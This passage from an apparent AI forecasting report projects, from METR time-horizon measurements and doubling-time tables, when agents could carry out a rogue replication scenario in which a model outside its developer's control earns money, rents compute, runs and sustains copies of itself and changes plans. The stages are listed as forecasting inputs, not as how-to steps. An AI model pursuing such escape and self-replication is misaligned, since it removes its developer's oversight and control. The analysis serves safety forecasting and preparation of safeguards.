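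Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours in April 2026 isn't directly comparable with the projection of 13 hours 25 minutes, which was for OpenAI's models on the older suite. METR measured Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on the newer suite, where the equivalent projection is nearly 20 hours. Anthropic also started from a higher level, since Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the newer suite. If METR had allowed Anthropic the same growth as OpenAI, its worst case for April would have been about 26 hours. The 16-hour minimum is below that, but the interval for Mythos Preview extends to 55 hours, so its true horizon may be above 26 hours.

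The time horizon of Anthropic's models rose from 5 hours 20 minutes to at least 16 hours in under five months, which is 1.6 doublings, or about one every three months. METR's worst case for OpenAI implied the same pace, if the measured horizon of OpenAI's model was correct. Public OpenAI models stayed well below that projection, but Anthropic's models improved about as fast as the worst case over the same months. A forecaster who wants to know when any agent could carry out a scenario should therefore project from the best model available, whoever made it, rather than rely on a ceiling for one developer.

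One success is also weak evidence that the method gives reliable worst cases. A projection that holds only 80% of the time, rather than the intended 97.5%, should still usually pass a single test.

### Checking the judgment

The six months ended in May 2026, and nothing in METR's measurements suggests that its verdict on OpenAI was wrong. But if Cotra's November guess about Anthropic's researchers is right, Anthropic has since reached the tenfold speed-up that METR had thought unlikely at a 20-hour horizon, with the best public models at about 40 hours, only one doubling higher. Anthropic's internal models were probably stronger than the public ones, so the true gap may be larger, but it still seems small compared with the uncertainty in any single measured horizon.

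Reaching that threshold would not mean a catastrophe is close. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR based its 2026 risk assessments, including the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, mainly on model evaluations and non-public information from the companies, rather than on a projected time horizon.

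## A full calculation for one scenario

The calculation below combines the earlier steps for rogue replication. It expresses each adjustment in doublings of the time horizon so that the adjustments can be added, then converts the total to months.

### The assumptions

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Current horizon | 40 hours at 50% success | Press accounts of METR's newest measurements |
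| Starting date | Early December 2026 | A choice |
| Doubling time | 3.6 months, staying constant | Reported, but the constancy is an assumption |
| Longest task in each stage | 12 to 160 hours for a skilled newcomer | Illustrative guesses |
| Required success rate | 80% if a failure could end the scenario, 50% if the agent can try again | A choice |
| Slope of the success curve | 0.6 | METR's average for software tasks |
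| Messiness | Three doublings for planning, less for tidier stages | A judgment from a few studies |
| Domain factor | 40 for renting computers through a screen, 4 for dealing with customers, none elsewhere | Benchmark scores for the first, a guess for the second |
| Opponents | Nobody makes a determined effort to shut the copies down | A simplification |
| The agent | One model, already outside its developer's control, does every stage | A simplification |
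| Total work and waiting | 1,000 working hours at ten times human speed, plus eight weeks of waiting | Illustrative guesses |

Starting from December probably makes the dates slightly too late. Faisal names GPT-6 Astra as one of the models with a horizon of about a work week, and Astra was already leading a public benchmark in late September. Counting from then would make every date at least two months earlier. The calculation keeps December so that its dates match those given earlier in the report.

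### Doublings for each stage

For each stage, the number of doublings still needed is

$$n = \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{stage hours}}{40}\right) + \text{success rate} + \text{messiness} + \text{domain}$$

with the last three terms also in doublings. A negative total means that agents can already do the stage at the required rate.

| Stage | Hours | Length gap | Success rate | Messiness | Domain | Total | Capability date |
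|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn money | 32 | −0.3 | 0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.4 | Early December 2027 |
| Obtain computing power | 12 | −1.7 | 0 | 0 | 5.3 | 3.6 | Early January 2028 |
| Set up working copies | 24 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | Already reached |
| Keep the copies running | 80 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0 | 5.0 | Early June 2028 |
| Change plans | 160 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 0 | 6.8 | Late December 2028 |

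Changing plans takes the longest to reach, so it determines the date for the scenario. Its messiness penalty is 2.5 doublings instead of three because the 80% success rate already accounts for mistakes that the agent can't undo.

The same stage, line by line:

| Step | Doublings | Running total | Date so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 40 hours to 160 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Mid-July 2027 |
| From 50% success to 80% | 2.3 | 4.3 | Late March 2028 |
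| Messiness | 2.5 | 6.8 | Late December 2028 |
| Work outside software | 0 | 6.8 | Late December 2028 |
| Work and waiting, 60 days | None | 6.8 | Mid-February 2029 |

The 6.8 doublings take 24.5 months. With a doubling time of seven months, they take almost 48 months, and the capability date is late November 2030.

By late December 2028, the other four stages would have success rates between 87% and 99% per attempt. Multiplying all five stages' rates gives a 57% chance that the agent completes the whole scenario without a retry. If it can retry nine in ten of its failures in the first three stages, the chance rises to about 72%. Both figures treat the stages as independent.

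On METR's scale, an agent that meets the planning requirement would have a 50% horizon of about 4,500 hours, or more than two work years. The planning takes only 160 hours, but the horizon is longer because the agent must be more reliable and the work is messier. No test has tasks close to 4,500 hours long, so the calculation assumes that the success curve keeps its shape far beyond the data. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is at much shorter task lengths, but there could be others at longer ones.

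### A check on the method

A rougher version of the calculation starts from METR's April 2026 time-horizon estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. It uses a target of one work month and applies a tenfold penalty for messiness and all other differences between tests and real work.

| Step | Doublings from 16 hours, April 2026 | Doublings from 40 hours, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
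| To a work month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| To 80% success | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Tenfold penalty | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Total | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| Date, doubling every 3.6 months | Late 2028 | Late March 2029 |
| Date, doubling every 7 months | Mid-2031 | Early June 2031 |

The two starting points give results within a few months of each other. They differ because going from 16 hours to 40 is only 1.3 doublings, while eight months at the faster pace would have produced 2.2. Most of that shortfall comes from counting the months up to December. If Astra had already reached its horizon by late September, the 1.3 doublings took less than six months, or about four months each. The two horizons also come from different task suites, so the comparison isn't evidence of a slowdown.

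### Why the doubling time matters more than the hours

The wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings. The hours affect the wait only through the logarithm that gives the number of doublings, whereas an error in the doubling time applies to every doubling.

If the estimated hours are 10% too low, the date should be about two weeks later, however many doublings remain. If the doubling time is 10% too low, the wait should be 10% longer, which adds 2.5 months in the central case. With 6.8 doublings to go, a 15% error in the doubling time shifts the date as much as a twofold error in the hours.

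The earlier advice was to put more effort into establishing what agents can do now than into refining the trend, because the planning stage seemed two doublings away. Accounting for the success rate and messiness more than triples that distance, so refining the trend now deserves more of the effort.

### Changing one input at a time

Each row changes one input and keeps the others at their central values. Shifts are in months from late December 2028, except in the last row, where the shift applies to the completion date.

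| Input | Favorable to agents | Date moves earlier by | Unfavorable to agents | Date moves later by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 3 months | 4 | 7 months | 23 |
| Shape of the trend | Each doubling takes 80% as long as the last | 10 | Each takes 20% longer | 20 |
| Required success rate | 50% | 8 | 99% | 19 |
| Messiness of planning | 0.5 doublings | 7 | 6.5 doublings | 14 |
| Opponents | None, as in the central case | 0 | Defenses that improve every year | 17 |
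| Hours for every stage | A quarter | 7 | Four times | 7 |
| Current horizon | 80 hours | 4 | 20 hours | 4 |
| Best unreleased model | Six months ahead | 6 | No lead, as in the central case | 0 |
| Curve used for 80% success | Constant hazard | 2 | Weibull, $k = 0.6$ | 1.5 |
| Computer-use factor | 40, as in the central case | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Work and waiting | Almost none | 2 | Nine months | 7 |

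The row for opponents uses the earlier example, in which defenders keep raising the requirement for keeping the copies running. With the success rate and messiness included, that stage would need eight doublings at an effective 5.1 months each, which would take until early May 2030. It would replace planning as the slowest stage.

Using a computer-use factor of 100 instead of 40 has no effect, because agents would still be able to rent computers before they could do the planning. But if computer use improved as slowly as driving, renting computers would delay the whole scenario until late November 2032. A table like this can miss important effects because it covers only the changes someone chose to test.

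Most of the large shifts make the date later, partly because the central doubling time is already close to the fastest measured pace, while the slow case returns to the long-run average. The table doesn't show how likely each change is, so this pattern doesn't mean that the central date is too early.

### Combining the uncertainties

Adding up all the unfavorable shifts would give an implausibly late date, because the inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. A simulation avoids this by drawing a random value for every input, calculating the date, and repeating the process thousands of times.

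The calculation below covers the planning stage. The first distribution comes from METR's measurement of how much estimated task lengths differ from the times people actually take, and the others are judgments. METR models that error as lognormal, with a standard deviation of 1.05 in natural logarithms, or 1.5 doublings.

| Input | Distribution | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours for planning | Lognormal | 160 | 42 to 615 |
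| Current horizon in hours | Lognormal | 40 | 20 to 80 |
| Doublings for 80% success | Normal | 2.3 | 1.7 to 3.0 |
| Doublings for messiness | Normal | 2.5 | 0.6 to 4.4 |
| Doubling time in months, averaged over the wait | Lognormal | 3.6 | 1.8 to 7.2 |

The last row covers possible changes in the doubling time as well as its present value. If each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, the doubling time averages about two months over the central wait. If each takes 20% longer than the one before, it averages 6.5 months.

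That range is deliberately wide. In January 2026, Cotra put her 20th percentile for the end of the year at about 15 hours and her 80th at about 40, a spread of 1.4 doublings. In the distribution used here, the same two percentiles are about three doublings apart over a year.

Each run of the simulation has four steps:

1. Draw the hours and the current horizon, and take the base-2 logarithm of their ratio.
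2. Draw the two penalties and add them to get the number of doublings. If the total is negative, set it to zero.
3. Draw a doubling time and multiply it by the total.
4. Add the result to early December 2026 for the capability date, and another 60 days for the completion date.

With inputs this simple, numerical integration gives the percentiles that the simulation would settle on after a very large number of runs. These are the results when the draws are independent:

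| Percentile | Wait in months | Capability date | Completion date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 10 | Late September 2027 | Late November 2027 |
| 25th | 15 | Early March 2028 | Early May 2028 |
| 50th | 23 | Mid-November 2028 | Mid-January 2029 |
| 75th | 36 | Early December 2029 | Early February 2030 |
| 90th | 53 | Late April 2031 | Late June 2031 |

On these assumptions, agents have slightly less than a one in five chance of reaching the planning requirement by the end of 2027. That figure matters more than the median for someone preparing safeguards.

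The 80% range is 43 months wide. If the doubling time were known to be exactly 3.6 months, the range would shrink to 21 months. If everything except the doubling time were known exactly, the range would still be 37 months wide. With the doubling time known, timing four successful attempts at the planning stage would narrow the range only from 21 months to about 17, because messiness would remain uncertain.

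The simulation treats planning as the slowest stage in every run. A fuller version would sample a date for each of the five stages in every run and use the latest. Any of the other four stages could then delay the scenario, and the median date would be about two months later.

A single average doubling time also can't represent an abrupt change. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's findings at Anthropic puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human researchers, possibly less than a year away. A forecaster who takes that seriously should give it its own probability and set of dates rather than stretch the lower end of the distribution.

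### Inputs that move together

Independent draws are convenient, but several of the inputs share causes.

The estimates of the current horizon and the doubling time depend on the same test tasks, so errors in the two tend to move the date in the same direction. Drawing correlated values for them, as METR did in its projection for OpenAI's models, therefore widens the range of dates.

The scenario's hours and the current horizon can be wrong in the same direction too, but here the errors cancel. If experts overestimate long tasks by a factor of two in both the suite and the scenario, the ratio of the scenario's hours to the horizon is still correct. A correlation of 0.5 between these errors would reduce the standard deviation of the number of doublings from 2.3 to 2.1.

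The messiness penalty may also be linked to the doubling time. If AI companies keep making their fastest gains on work that a program can check, a large penalty would tend to occur together with a long doubling time on messy work, which would make the latest dates even later.

### How double counting arises

Correlated inputs mainly change the width of the range, while double counting moves the whole range later because the forecaster lowers the estimate of agents' ability twice for the same failures.

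The messiness penalty and the higher success rate overlap in two ways. One is that both account for irreversible mistakes, and the central case corrects for this by taking half a doubling off the messiness penalty. A forecaster who lowers the required success rate to 50% should add that half doubling back, so the date moves 6.5 months earlier, not the eight months shown in the table.

The other overlap is between the 80% success requirement and the messiness penalty. Agents' success falls gradually with task length partly because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore partly allows for the task being unusually hard. But a forecaster who has scored the planning stage as messy already knows it is unusually hard and has added a penalty for that, so also requiring 80% success partly counts the same difficulty twice.

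We can roughly estimate the size of this overlap. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that length didn't explain. If differences between tasks caused the whole spread, removing that quarter would multiply the 2.3 doublings by $\sqrt{0.75}$, giving 2.0, and make the date about a month earlier. The central case leaves out this adjustment because it is small and the estimate is crude.

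Figures from real workplaces can cause much larger errors if a forecaster repeats adjustments that the figures already include. According to Faisal, OpenAI's models have an adjusted 80% horizon of about 16 minutes on tasks that the company's own staff give them. That figure reflects messy work and the stricter success rate. Going from 16 minutes to 160 hours takes 9.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months each, the date is mid-September 2029, about nine months after the central date. A forecaster who added the usual 2.3 doublings for success and 2.5 for messiness would get mid-February 2031, 17 months later than their own assumptions imply.

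Even 9.2 doublings may be too many, because the 16 minutes may be the time for an employee who already knows the work, while the 160 hours are for a newcomer. For the same reason, combining Naam's ratios between trend-based and workplace horizons with a separate correction for familiarity could count the effect of familiarity twice.

### Checking someone else's date

Suppose someone predicts that agents will be able to carry out a dangerous month-long project by late August 2027. The forecast starts from 40 hours and uses the 129-day doubling time that Malo and colleagues calculated for models since 2023. The arithmetic is correct, since 2.06 doublings of 129 days take about 266 days. Six questions show how much the date leaves out:

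1. Which horizon does it start from? The 40 hours come from METR's new suite, but the 129 days come from the old one and exclude models with horizons above 16 hours. A reader should also ask when the model came out, and whether a better one might exist inside a company.
2. Whose hours are they? If the month is a specialist's estimate and a newcomer would need twice as long, the date moves by one doubling, or 129 days.
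3. What success rate does it assume? A forecast that doesn't give one is probably using 50%. Requiring 80% adds almost ten months at this doubling time.
4. What penalty does it include for messy work and work outside software? This forecast has none. Adding 2.5 doublings for messiness takes another ten and a half months. If a forecast does include a penalty, the reader should find out what the underlying comparison measured, in case it already covers reliability or familiarity.
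5. What shape does the trend have? Here the doubling time stays constant. A forecaster should be able to give the date for at least one faster and one slower shape.
6. Does the date mean ability or completion? This one means ability. Malo and colleagues keep the two apart in their own subject. They found that agents' capacity to build software had risen sharply, while purchased software had still gained a larger share of investment in the United States.

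Changing only the answers to the second, third and fourth questions moves the date from late August 2027 to mid-September 2029.
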